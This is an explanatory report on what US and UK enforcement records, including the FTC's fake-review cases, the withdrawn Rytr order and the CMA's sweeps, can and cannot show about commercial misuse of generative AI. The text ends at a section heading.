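# What enforcement records reveal about everyday commercial misuse of generative AI

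## What counts as everyday commercial misuse, and what is an enforcement record?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. Everyday commercial misuse means using such software to deceive customers, platforms or payers for ordinary commercial gain, with tools anyone can buy. A payer is anyone who pays because of a claim, such as a shop that grants a refund. Most public numbers on the subject come from enforcement records, which are counts or case files that regulators, platforms, police bodies or AI companies produce when they act on or learn of suspected misuse.

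Everyday commercial misuse is one part of a wider category. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) sorted 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They counted as misuse any deliberate use of generative AI that may cause harm downstream, plus attacks on the AI systems themselves. Their definition includes election robocalls, sexual deepfakes and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Everyday commercial misuse excludes these and covers only money-making cases in which the deceiver needs little more than a subscription. Like their definition, it also excludes accidents, such as a shop's chatbot inventing a returns policy.

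It takes five main forms.

- Fake reviews praise or attack a product on behalf of a customer who never had the experience.
- Invented shops are businesses that do not exist, or are not what they claim to be, behind generated photographs and a made-up founder.
- False endorsements credit a product to a celebrity or expert who never recommended it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly summary from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment clubs that do this with AI-generated videos and voices.
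- Mass-produced books and music are works that somebody generates in bulk and sells as human work, or as someone else's. One case in Marchal and colleagues' collection was a ChatGPT replica of an author's book on a rare subject, on sale at Amazon.
- In AI-scripted scams, a chatbot writes the fraudster's side of the conversation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned for using ChatGPT in this way, and for translation and impersonation.

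This report includes the scam networks, which OpenAI thought probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, even though they are not ordinary local businesses. "Everyday" describes the tool and the motive, so it can cover schemes involving large sums.

Fake reviews need a tighter definition than the rest because people often treat "fake" and "AI-written" as synonyms. A fake review is one that does not reflect a real customer's real experience, whoever or whatever wrote it. British law uses much the same test. *Fake reviews* (2025), the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance on a ban that began that April, covers any review that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". By this definition, a diner can use a chatbot to write up her honest complaints and still post a genuine review, and a student who is paid to praise a kettle she has never seen writes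 a fake one even without AI.

Paid reviews from people who did use the product are harder to classify. The CMA bans them if the reviewer conceals the payment, but treats them as a separate category from fake reviews. *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, a policy paper from the British consumer group Which?, classifies them as "misleading". The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also lists buying positive or negative reviews separately from selling fake ones. A platform that counts the two together will report a higher number than one that separates them, even if their users wrote the same things.

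### From the act to the published figure

Suppose a man who sells garlic presses on a large shopping site asks a chatbot for fifty five-star reviews in different voices, then posts them over a weekend from accounts he has bought. This example is invented, but platforms and regulators do take the steps described next.

A person or a system has to notice the reviews. Large platforms screen reviews with machine-learning software before publication, and Which? reports that this software increasingly relies on reviewers' behaviour, such as bursts of activity. Suppose it blocks twenty of the fifty because the accounts all posted within the same hour, and the other thirty go live. The result would be the same if people had typed all fifty by hand, since the software based its decision on timing. Nobody has made an AI attribution, which is the decision to record an incident as involving AI, together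 with the evidence for it. The AI involvement is therefore already missing from the record, even for the twenty reviews the platform caught.

Someone now has to complain about the thirty reviews that got through. Most shoppers cannot tell that they are fake, and Which? argues that opaque reporting systems discourage those who can. Platforms told Which? that most of the reviews users report turn out to be genuine. Businesses complain readily, but mainly about bad reviews of themselves. On Trustpilot, a large review site, they overwhelmingly flag one-star reviews. Only rival sellers are bothered by fifty flattering reviews of a garlic press. Sometimes an outsider exposes the fakes. After an undercover investigation by Which?, Trustpilot removed suspected fakes from the businesses involved and sent cease-and-desist notices to those it had not already known about. Shame often stops scam victims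 from reporting, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons why victims of AI-enabled fraud keep quiet. The reporting rate, the share of victims or witnesses who report an incident to the body that keeps the record, is therefore always an estimate.

Suppose a rival reports fifteen of the garlic-press reviews. A moderator accepts twelve as fake and leaves the other three alone because those accounts have long, ordinary histories. But review brokers use old accounts because they look genuine, so the three could also be fake. A missing purchase would not settle the matter either, since the CMA counts an honest review of a gift as genuine.

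Even moderators who suspect that someone used a chatbot will struggle to show it. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), a study of customers who support refund claims with AI-made images, found that merchants and platform staff had the same difficulty. One participant had no professional tool for checking images. Another had tried using AI to detect AI and found the answers unconvincing. Such cases will normally be recorded as ordinary disputes. Police and industry records are little better. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that incident reports rarely specify which model the criminals used.

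The platform then deletes the twelve reviews. It might also close the accounts, put a warning on the seller's page or expel him. Its response can depend on who complained. When Which? wrote its paper, before the British ban, Trustpilot would remove a review flagged by a business if the reviewer did not answer a request for proof. If a consumer had flagged the same review, Trustpilot would leave it up even without an answer. The CMA suggests that publishers notify it of systematic breaches by one trader. One weekend of garlic-press reviews probably falls short of that, so no official ever opens a case.

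Finally, at the end of the year, the platform publishes its removal count, the number of items it says it blocked or took down in the period. The count includes thirty-two of the reviews (twenty blocked, twelve deleted). Eighteen fakes are still up. The platform doesn't mention AI or the seller alongside the total. Some platforms would publish even less. Which? complained that some companies only occasionally give a number, and without context.

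*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar path into public AI incident databases as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise the part AI played, a record must exist and survive, it must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Biases at these stages multiply. If half the cases reaching each filter passed it, fewer than two in a hundred would enter the database.

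### Four records and their units

Four kinds of body keep records that bear on everyday commercial misuse, and each counts a different thing.

| Record | Who makes it | What one entry is | What triggers an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' cases | Consumer authorities such as the FTC and CMA | A company | A decision to warn, investigate or sue |
| Platform removal reports | Shopping, review and map sites | An item blocked or taken down | A software flag, a user's report or a staff investigation |
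| Fraud complaints | Police bodies such as the FBI | A complaint from one complainant | A victim fills in a form |
| AI companies' ban reports | OpenAI and its competitors | An account, or a network of accounts | The company detects misuse of its own product |

Regulators send these letters to firms, so the number of letters doesn't show how many fake reviews were involved. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the recipient five business days to name the person in charge of its review policies. A firm that receives this letter may have ten fake reviews or ten thousand. In Britain, the CMA sent advisory letters to 54 firms after a sweep of review publishers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

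The FBI counts complaints, and warns that one person may file several. It gives each complaint a single crime type, and fake reviews are not one of the types. If a shopper misled by the garlic-press reviews complained, her complaint would fall under something like non-delivery, which includes goods of lower quality than promised. The bureau can also add a label if the complaint refers to artificial intelligence.

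AI companies publish selected cases. One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to attract young men in Indonesia. The same scheme could also appear as dozens of deleted profiles in a social network's records and a handful of complaints in police records, but be missing from a consumer regulator's. Adding these records together would count one scheme many times, and the total would have no consistent unit. Double counting can also happen within one kind of record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some actors use different AI models at different stages of their work, so two AI companies could each ban part of the same operation.

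The series also rise and fall for reasons other than changes in misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which combines several of them into one index of AI incidents, notes that disclosures by AI companies grow when the companies invest more in detection. It adds that notices under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may include duplicates, because several users can report the same item, and that nobody can match the notices to the actions platforms then took. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports, warns that such data usually reflects reporting behaviour more than occurrence. An analyst can reasonably compare the four series to see whether they move together, but not add them up.

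### AI as tool, as sales claim and as detector

Headlines about AI and consumer deception mix up three kinds of story. Only stories in which AI is the tool of the deception, as when a garlic-press seller uses it to generate his reviews, count as everyday commercial misuse.

AI-washing is a false or exaggerated claim that a product or service uses AI, or about what its AI can do. The claim is about AI, but a person may well have written every word of it. Regulators handle both AI-washing and deception carried out with generative AI under the general law on deceptive practices, so the two easily end up in one tally of "AI enforcement". Fenwick's *The FTC Cracks Down on Fake Reviews with New Rule*, a law firm's note, mentions the agency's guidelines on honest advertising of AI products in the same sentence as its earlier action on misused reviews.

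Platforms also use AI to catch deception. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that AI tools took down most of the fake reviews that Trustpilot removed in 2024. That statistic doesn't measure how many of the reviews a chatbot wrote, and people could have written all of them.

A single case can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, a firm might advertise an "AI reputation engine" but employ people to type fake reviews. If a regulator sued, its press release would mention AI and the case would concern fake reviews, but none of the text would be AI-written.

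### Numerator, denominator and prevalence

Prevalence is the number of items or transactions of a given kind (the numerator) divided by the total number examined (the denominator). A removal count provides at best the numerator, so it cannot establish prevalence by itself.

If the shopping site received 1,000 reviews that month and the seller's fifty were the only fakes, prevalence among submitted reviews was 5%. The software blocked twenty fakes, so 980 reviews went live, thirty of them fake, or 3.1%. After the moderator deleted twelve more, eighteen fakes remained among 968 reviews, or 1.9%. The removal count was 32. If the seller submits fifty fakes among 1,000 reviews again the next month, but better software blocks forty-five and nobody reports the other five, the removal count rises about 40%, to 45, although the seller made the same effort. Prevalence among reviews at publication falls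 from 3.1% to 0.5% (5 in 955). None of these figures measures the prevalence of AI-written reviews, because the site never counted them.

The two counts in a rate of fake reviews have to come from the same stage, such as submission or display. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that people shared more than 1 billion reviews on Google Maps in 2025. That total is a suitable denominator for everything Google blocked or removed, but much less suitable for the fakes still on display. Those are better estimated by drawing a sample of published reviews and judging it by hand. Which? urged large review sites to do this and pointed to Meta, which already samples views of content on Facebook to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. Sampling views produces a different estimate from sampling posts, because it gives more weight to a fake that ten thousand people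 saw than to one nobody opened.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest framing every count as a question about how many events of a given kind occur per period among subjects exposed in a given way. This helps because a raw count mixes people's willingness to report, the scale of AI use and the amount of harm per use. They treat recorded cases as a minimum, since the true number can't be lower than the number already recorded. That is reasonable for their databases of news reports, but less so for platform removals, because software and aggrieved businesses also take down genuine reviews, and removal counts include those mistakes.

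For scams, the bigger difficulty is the denominator, the total number of attempts. Review sites know how many reviews they received, but fraudsters do not disclose their attempts, and most people who ignore a scam message never report it. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to deepfake scams, they had to record the trend as unclassifiable.

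## What have US fake-review cases found about AI?

Of the four kinds of record, regulators' cases come closest to describing how a scheme worked, because a regulator that sues a company usually has to explain who wrote the reviews. Most public US cases come from the FTC, which took at least ten public actions involving reviews between September 2024 and early December 2026. Only one, against the writing-software company Rytr, centred on AI-written reviews, and the FTC set aside its order in that case in December 2025. In the other cases, the reviewers the FTC identified were nearly always people, such as employees, the owner's relatives, or tenants who wanted a rent discount.

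### How the rule treats AI-written reviews

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials (16 CFR Part 465) took effect on 21 October 2024. *Seeing Stars* (Dudukovich, 2026), a lawyer's guide for businesses, divides it into six bans. A business may not write, buy or publish fake reviews. It may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Insiders may not review the business without disclosing their connection. The business may not present a review site it controls as independent. It may not suppress bad reviews by making threats or by presenting a filtered selection as all of its reviews. It also may not buy or sell fake followers and likes.

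Under the FTC's rule on fake reviews, a review is fake if the reviewer does not exist, never used the product, or materially misrepresents the experience. The FTC addressed AI in a footnote to its explanation of the rule, confirming that the rule covers AI-generated reviews and saying it hoped this would deter people from using AI to fake them. The agency had little experience of such reviews at the time. The law required it to address whether fake reviews were prevalent, and it cited lawsuits, platform statistics, academic research and foreign regulators' experience to show that they were. On AI, it cited only reporting about tools that made fake reviews easier to write. It announced the Rytr case a month later.

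According to FTC staff guidance, ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they say in a review, even if they have a chatbot write it, but review brokers can be. Advertisers may use AI-generated presenters unless the testimonial is false or the presenter is a celebrity lookalike who appears to endorse something without the celebrity's permission. A shop that merely hosts reviews has no duty under the rule to check whether they are fake. A business that pays a third party to generate reviews should watch for warning signs. The staff's examples, none of which concern how the text reads, are reviews that appear too soon after purchase, an unusual number of reviews in a short period, and reviews of the wrong product.

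A business that writes a fake review breaks the rule by doing so, but one that buys reviews breaks it only if it knew or should have known that they were false. A court can impose a civil penalty only if it also finds that the violator actually knew the rule prohibited the practice, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. A violator without that knowledge may still have to compensate consumers.

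The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. If a court counted each fake review as a violation, a thousand could cost a business $53 million. Actual payments have been far smaller. The supplement seller TruHeight, whose staff allegedly wrote several thousand reviews, settled for $750,000.

### Ten actions and who wrote the reviews

The table combines the FTC's list of review-related announcements with later FTC cases. Several announcements on the list, such as the one about the business-finance firm Seek Capital, have headlines about other charges. The table entries for Leader Automotive, a car-dealer group, and NextMed, a telehealth company, repeat the charge in the FTC's headline.

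| Action | The reviews | Alleged part of AI in them | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rytr (September 2024) | Subscribers generated them with Rytr's tool, 24 of them more than 10,000 each | Wrote the text | Final order December 2024; set aside December 2025 |
| Sitejabber (late 2024) | Real customers who had not yet received what they bought | None in the writing; the FTC called the platform "AI-enabled" | Final order |
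| Leader Automotive (late 2024) | "Bogus reviews" | None mentioned | Joint action with Illinois |
| Growth Cave (2025) | Testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for the company | None mentioned | Settlement with a ban on selling business opportunities and credit repair |
| NextMed (2025) | "Fake reviews" | None mentioned | Final order |
| Ten warning letters (December 2025) | Tenants and clients, plus friends and family of staff, in incentive schemes | None mentioned | Recipients had to reply within five business days |
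| TruHeight (April 2026) | Employees wrote several thousand; customers received free or cheaper products for five stars | Bots posted software-generated comments on social media | $4 million judgment, $750,000 payable |
| Premium Home Service (May 2026) | Owner, staff, relatives and hired third parties, for thousands of invented firms | None mentioned | Lawsuit filed |
| Digital Forensics (October 2026) | "Deceptive review practices" | None mentioned | Court temporarily halted the business |
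| Shein (November 2026) | Real customers, whose negative reviews the company suppressed | None mentioned | Proposed $100 million settlement |

TruHeight sold supplements that it said would make children and teenagers taller. According to the FTC, until at least November 2024 TruHeight's website carried several thousand five-star reviews that supposedly came from customers but were written by its own employees. The FTC said the company also used bots to run fake social media profiles, which posted software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The agency did not specify whether a language model wrote the comments or a simple script picked them from a list, so an analyst could reasonably count TruHeight as an AI case or leave it out. Either way, TruHeight had staff write its product reviews even though it was already using bots to post comments. When the FTC finalised the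 order, it announced that it would suspend the rest of the $4 million judgment once the company and its two owners had paid $750,000, because they could not afford the full amount.

The FTC has documented the reviews in the Premium Home Service case far more thoroughly. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), which the Justice Department filed jointly with Illinois, describes a Chicago-area business that posed as thousands of local electricians, plumbers and heating firms. One listed the address of a doughnut shop, and another listed the address of a town fountain. Callers reached representatives who were mostly overseas, paid a fee, and often waited for a technician who never came. The plaintiffs allege that the scheme had been running since at least 2018, several years before ChatGPT was released, and that it took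 tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 consumers.

The owner, his staff and relatives, or others acting for them, allegedly also invented customers to make the fake firms look reputable. Around January 2024, "Lance Smith" posted twenty-nine five-star reviews of electrical contractors around the country, all invented by the defendants. Three of his reviews praise a "highly skilled" team, and the "owner" of one firm replied to him by thanking "James". For a duct-cleaning company supposedly in Pennsylvania, sixteen of forty-two reviews came from accounts with email addresses in Peru, Thailand and Kenya. The defendants admitted that they used outside contractors, including search-optimisation firms, to supply or change reviews, and that they knew some of the reviews did not come from customers.

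The Lance Smith reviews read a lot like chatbot output. They are polished, repeat the same praise in a slightly different order, and date from about a year after ChatGPT became popular. But a person with a template could have written them too, and the plaintiffs don't raise the question in their account of the reviews. They didn't need to, because the fake names were missing from the customer database and some of the profile photographs belonged to real strangers, including a professor in North Carolina. That is much better evidence than a guess about writing style, and it proves everything the rule requires. Trying to prove AI authorship as well would take extra work and give the defence another point to attack, without increasing the penalty. In a case like this one, the lack of an AI attribution is therefore very weak evidence that nobody used AI.

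The ten warning letters allege a different kind of abuse, offering incentives for reviews, so they would not show whether any of the reviewers had help from a chatbot. Near Media's *5-Star Fraud* used a freedom-of-information release to identify the recipients as three personal injury law firms, an accountant and six property managers. The law firms allegedly paid employees $50, in cash or gift cards, for each five-star review from friends or relatives who had never been clients. One landlord entered tenants in a raffle for a 50-inch television if they posted five stars, and another offered $10 Starbucks cards. By the definitions used here, the law firms' reviews are fake and many of the tenants' reviews are merely bought.

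The two most recent cases count as review actions but add nothing on AI. Digital Forensics sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. Smalley (2026), in *FTC*, reports that the company allegedly took at least $60 million between February 2023 and July 2026 for services it did not provide. *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) briefly mentions deceptive review practices as an additional charge. Johnson (2026), in *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services*, reports an allegation that the company "generated fake evidence", but this phrase does not indicate generative AI, since evidence can be faked without it.

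The case against Shein, the fast-fashion retailer, is a weaker fit. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the commission's charges covered shipping times, the origin of cotton and product reviews, and that the order will prohibit the company from suppressing negative reviews. Shein denies liability. On 3 December, Hooke's *Shopped at Shein?* (2026) still described the settlement as proposed. Hiding real complaints is illegal, but it doesn't create fake reviews, so a strict count of fake-review cases would exclude Shein.

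### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a general writing assistant with 43 settings for text such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, one setting was "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the user chose a language, a tone such as "critical" or "funny" and a level of creativity, typed in a few words, and asked for up to three versions. A subscription cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text.

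FTC investigators quoted user sessions to show what the tool produced. One user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another entered a few words about a roof inspection and received a recommendation from a roofer who had supposedly used the company for more than two years. Neither the shedding nor the two years came from what the users had entered. The FTC argued that reviews with invented details like these would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted them.

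It also had Rytr's usage records, which make this the only case on the list with figures for AI-written reviews. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, more than 1,200 a day. A third generated hundreds for garage-door companies in named cities, including Beverly Hills and Grand Rapids. Another generated thousands for a business whose name matched the business email address used to sign up.

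If the 24 heaviest users are among the 114, and the 114 among the 630, these figures imply that Rytr's customers generated at least 480,000 reviews (83,000 and 39,200 for the two largest known users, 10,000 each for the other 22, 1,000 each for the next 90 and 100 each for the remaining 516). This total counts generated texts, whether or not anyone posted them. People who generate three versions may use one or none, and some of the handbag texts may have been filler for a seller's own website. Even if subscribers had posted all 480,000 on Google Maps in a single year, those reviews would have made up about 0.05% of the more than 1 billion that Google counted there in 2025. On a handful of movers' pages, though, a few hundred would be enough to outnumber the genuine reviews.

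The FTC brought two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It did not use the new rule because the rule had not yet taken effect. The rule might not have helped anyway, because FTC staff define a consumer review as an evaluation that someone has submitted to a website and that the site has published, and a draft in a text generator has been neither submitted nor published.

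The agency first charged Rytr with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that makes a supplier liable for equipping others to deceive. It also charged Rytr with unfairness. To prove unfairness, the agency must show that a practice seriously harms consumers or probably will, that they have no reasonable way to avoid the harm, and that the benefits to them or to competition don't make up for it. The agency argued that a tool for unlimited false reviews would pollute the market, that shoppers couldn't tell its output from real reviews, and that it had little or no legitimate use. The consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) supported the case in a public comment, stressing that the tool could produce a detailed review from a product name alone.

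Rytr settled, so no court ruled on either charge. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted 3-2 in December 2024 for a final order that barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they objected that the complaint speculated about potential injury without alleging actual injury, and that it gave too little weight to the benefits of a drafting aid. They also argued that "means and instrumentalities" normally applies to a marketer who makes a deceptive statement and passes it to others, but the FTC had not accused Rytr of making any misrepresentation itself. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards.

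Ferguson then became chairman, the majority left, and in July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 he and the only other commissioner, Mark Meador, voted 2-0 to withdraw the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they recognised three situations in which a supplier is liable for its customers' deception: it provided deceptive marketing material, it sold something inherently deceptive, or it knew (or had reason to know) that a customer would use the product to break the law. They found none of these in the complaint, though the third came closest. They accepted that Rytr's records showed users generating thousands of reviews, but found no allegation that the company knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published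 a review.

That gap is real and is the best argument against the case. The FTC had the generator's logs and could have searched review sites for matching text. If it did, it made no use of the results. The argument that the tool had honest uses is less convincing. The two commissioners wrote that the complaint acknowledged one such use, creating an editable first draft, and cited its seventh paragraph. That paragraph says only that the service quickly generates detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort, and a later one says the service has no significant legitimate use. A customer could edit a draft into an honest review of a real experience, but that can't explain one customer generating 83,000 reviews about moving house. For the heaviest users, the innocent explanations are limited to things like filler text and testing. Ferguson's pencil comparison also leaves out the feature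 the majority objected to most, that the tool itself supplied the false details.

It is harder to say whether Rytr had reason to know. A company that sells unlimited text for $29 a month may never look at what one subscriber does with it. The majority could have alleged that Rytr's staff noticed the handbag account, or that anyone looking at the logs would have, but it alleged neither. A narrower order, such as a cap on volume or a duty to investigate accounts with thousands of reviews, might have been easier to defend than a ban on the whole feature.

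Because of the reversal, counting complaints gives one US case of AI-written reviews, while counting orders in force gives none. The two commissioners rejected the legal theory but did not dispute the usage figures, so these remain usable evidence of what people did with the tool. The figures cover text generation and do not show how many fakes reached the public.

The decision also makes the FTC less likely to obtain logs like Rytr's in future, because it discourages cases against toolmakers. The FTC could count Rytr's reviews because it had investigated the company whose software wrote them. When it investigates a business that posts fakes, it sees the finished reviews, which don't show what wrote them. Reed Smith expects the agency to apply the "means and instrumentalities" theory more narrowly from now on. When the FTC withdrew the order, it said it would still pursue those who use AI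 to break the law, which would include Rytr's subscribers. But none of the cases in the table since then depends on AI-written reviews. In any such case, the agency will have to prove AI authorship with evidence from the user or leave open whether AI wrote the reviews, as it did with Premium Home Service.

### How much of the AI docket is AI-washing

The FTC announced the Rytr case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases it presented as a crackdown on deceptive AI claims and schemes. Reed Smith notes that three of the five were business-opportunity scams whose promoters claimed AI would help buyers earn money faster. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which had marketed its services as a substitute for a human lawyer. According to Perkins Coie's *Operation AI Comply*, the company also offered to check small-business websites for legal violations using only an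 email address, but did not do so. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

By the definitions used here, four cases were AI-washing, and in one, AI was the tool of the alleged deception. Since December 2025, the counts have been four and zero. In the four AI-washing cases, customers lost money because they believed in AI that did not work as advertised or did not exist.

The FTC's headlines can mislead anyone repeating this count. The title of its Sitejabber announcement called the company an "AI-enabled review platform", but the FTC charged it with misrepresenting ratings and reviews from real shoppers who were asked for them before their purchases arrived. A keyword search for "AI" and "reviews" in the FTC's announcements would return Sitejabber and Rytr but miss the case involving TruHeight's bots.

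The FTC seems likely to keep focusing on AI-washing. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that Ferguson has complained of AI companies making "wildly inaccurate" claims about their products, and that Rytr is the only AI-related case he has voted against as a commissioner. The order that released Rytr cites DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement that will continue. If the number of FTC cases labelled "AI" rises in the next few years, the increase will most likely come from AI-washing cases.

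### How a scheme becomes a case

The FTC issues an administrative complaint when it has reason to believe that someone has broken the law and considers a case to be in the public interest, so its cases are not a representative sample of businesses. With two commissioners and limited staff, it can bring only a few. According to DLA Piper, it alleged a violation in one case, Growth Cave, in the rule's first fourteen months. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes the warning letters, TruHeight and Premium Home Service as signs that enforcement is picking up. That may be right, but an increase in enforcement would not show that fake reviews are becoming more common.

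Complaints from the public strongly influence which fake-review schemes regulators pursue. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates December 22-26, 2025* (2026) reports that the ten warning letters were based on consumer complaints. This makes schemes with witnesses more likely to be caught. A landlord who offers a whole building raffle tickets for five-star reviews tells every tenant about the scheme, probably in writing, and a law firm that pays its staff for reviews has employees who can report it. A seller who generates fifty reviews alone has no witnesses, and AI makes it easier to work without accomplices. As businesses switch from paid reviewers to chatbots, complaint-driven cases could become a worse guide to fake reviews than they are now.

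Fake-review cases that reach the FTC also tend to involve more serious misconduct. TruHeight made unsupported health claims, Premium Home Service left people with flooded basements, and Digital Forensics allegedly charged frightened victims up to $20,000. Customers of these businesses had reason to complain. A seller with adequate products can buy or generate fake praise for years without giving customers a reason to complain to a regulator. The cases therefore overrepresent fraudulent businesses and underrepresent ordinary ones that cheat a little, which are probably more numerous.

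Politics affects the AI cases in particular. Reed Smith notes that the AI Action Plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure that none rests on a theory that unduly burdens AI innovation. Investigations that end at that stage leave no public trace, so nobody outside the agency can count them.

All of this limits what can be inferred from how little AI appears in the table. Even if the ten warning letters had gone to a random sample of businesses that break the rule, and the FTC had checked each one for AI, finding none would be compatible with a true share of about a quarter. At 26%, a random sample of ten would include no AI users about one time in twenty. The FTC did not choose at random, and nothing suggests that it checked for AI. The table is good evidence that businesses were still running large fake-review operations with human labour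 in 2024, but poor evidence of how many others had stopped using human labour.

The record also lags behind what businesses are doing. TruHeight's employee-written reviews stayed up until at least November 2024, and the FTC announced its complaint seventeen months later. The FTC sent Premium Home Service a formal demand for information in February 2024, and the lawsuit followed twenty-seven months later, in May 2026. At that pace, cases about reviews that businesses are generating in December 2026 would become public between mid-2028 and early 2029.

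## What have the UK and other regulators found?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can punish conduct that the FTC's rule does not cover. A website that publishes reviews in Britain must take steps to keep fakes out, even if it wrote none of them, and the CMA can fine it without going to court. By mid-October 2026 the CMA had checked the review policies of more than 100 businesses and opened investigations into five companies. It had not finished any of these investigations or publicly accused anyone of using AI to write reviews, though Singapore's regulator has made that accusation twice.

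### How the British ban works

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 banned fake reviews from 6 April 2025. Businesses may not post or commission them, hide that a reviewer was rewarded, or publish reviews in a misleading way, for example by leaving out the bad ones. The Act treats these practices as unfair in all circumstances, so the CMA doesn't have to show that a review changed anyone's decision to buy. As the law firm RPC explained in *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026), the rules also apply to "overall ratings, overall summaries, review counts and rankings", so a shop can break the law with a misleading star rating even if every review behind it is honest. Printed reviews count too, and Osborne Clarke's *CMA puts fake reviews and endorsements UK under spotlight* gives marketing letters as an example.

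Publishers must also take "such reasonable and proportionate steps as are necessary" to prevent and remove fake reviews and reviews with a hidden incentive. The FTC's rule places no such duty on shops that merely host reviews, which largely explains why the CMA's record differs so much from the American one. The CMA can fault a website after reading its published rules, without proving that any review on it is fake.

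Under the older law, the CMA had to take a company to court if it refused to change. Now the CMA can itself decide whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of global turnover. A company that breaks a formal promise to the CMA risks a fine of up to 5%, and one that withholds or falsifies information risks up to 1%. Before fining a company for an infringement, the CMA sends a provisional notice and lets the company respond. The CMA has no legal deadline for finishing a case.

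### Promises from Google and Amazon, then a sweep

The CMA's first results came before it had these powers. In January 2025, Google signed undertakings, which are formal promises to a regulator. According to Taylor Wessing, it agreed to improve its processes for tackling fake reviews and to impose sanctions that deter businesses from benefiting from them. Amazon gave undertakings later that year. According to Mondaq's *Amazon gives undertakings to CMA on fake and misleading reviews*, the CMA had suspected it of doing too little to detect and remove fakes, act on suspicious patterns, and punish those responsible. Amazon promised sanctions that include ending its relationship with a seller or limiting a customer's right to post reviews, according to RPC's *CMA secures undertakings from Amazon to combat fake reviews*.

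Anyone comparing either platform's removal counts before and after 2025 has to allow for these promises, because better screening alone can raise a count.

When the ban took effect, the CMA gave businesses three months to adjust. It then ran a sweep, checking the websites of more than 100 businesses for a published policy prohibiting fake reviews and an explanation of how the site treats reviews written for a reward. The CMA's *Online consumer reviews* (2025) reports that at 54 of the businesses, just over half, staff either couldn't find one of these or found it unclear, incomplete or hard to reach.

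A regulator can calculate a rate like this from a sweep because it also records the businesses that pass. An investigation that starts with a complaint about one seller can't produce a rate, because it reveals nothing about the sellers nobody complained about. A sweep therefore avoids the FTC's bias towards sellers whose customers complain. Freshfields, another law firm, took the sweep as a sign that the CMA would look for problems itself instead of relying solely on complaints.

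The CMA's rate of 50% to 53% measures missing or poor policies. The shopping site in the garlic-press example could have passed with a good policy while displaying eighteen fakes, and a small furniture shop that invites reviews only from people who have bought a sofa could have failed without a single fake. So the rate doesn't estimate how many sites carry fake reviews, or set an upper or lower limit on that number. It also may not hold for British websites in general, because the CMA chose which businesses to check. To measure fakes, staff would have had to sample each site's reviews, which is far more work than looking for a policy.

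The CMA wrote to all 54 businesses and asked each to explain what it had changed. It says that 90% made changes and 75% understood the rules better afterwards. These figures are encouraging, but they rest at least partly on the businesses' own replies. Checking the same sites again would show whether their policies had improved, but it would reveal little about fakes, since a company can publish a better policy without enforcing it.

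The CMA ran a second, larger sweep in 2025, on pricing. It checked more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors and sent advisory letters to 100. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the CMA also used "additional monitoring" to identify its concerns, so some recipients may not have been among the 400. A failure rate can be calculated only if the regulator separates its findings on the businesses it chose to check from what it learned in other ways.

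Sweeps also account for nearly all of the CMA's letters. Its one-year review, *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026), reports 157 advisory and warning letters sent between April 2025 and April 2026. The two sweeps produced 154 of these, so the total depends mostly on where the CMA chose to look. If the number halves next year, the most likely reason will be that the CMA ran one fewer sweep.

### Five investigations

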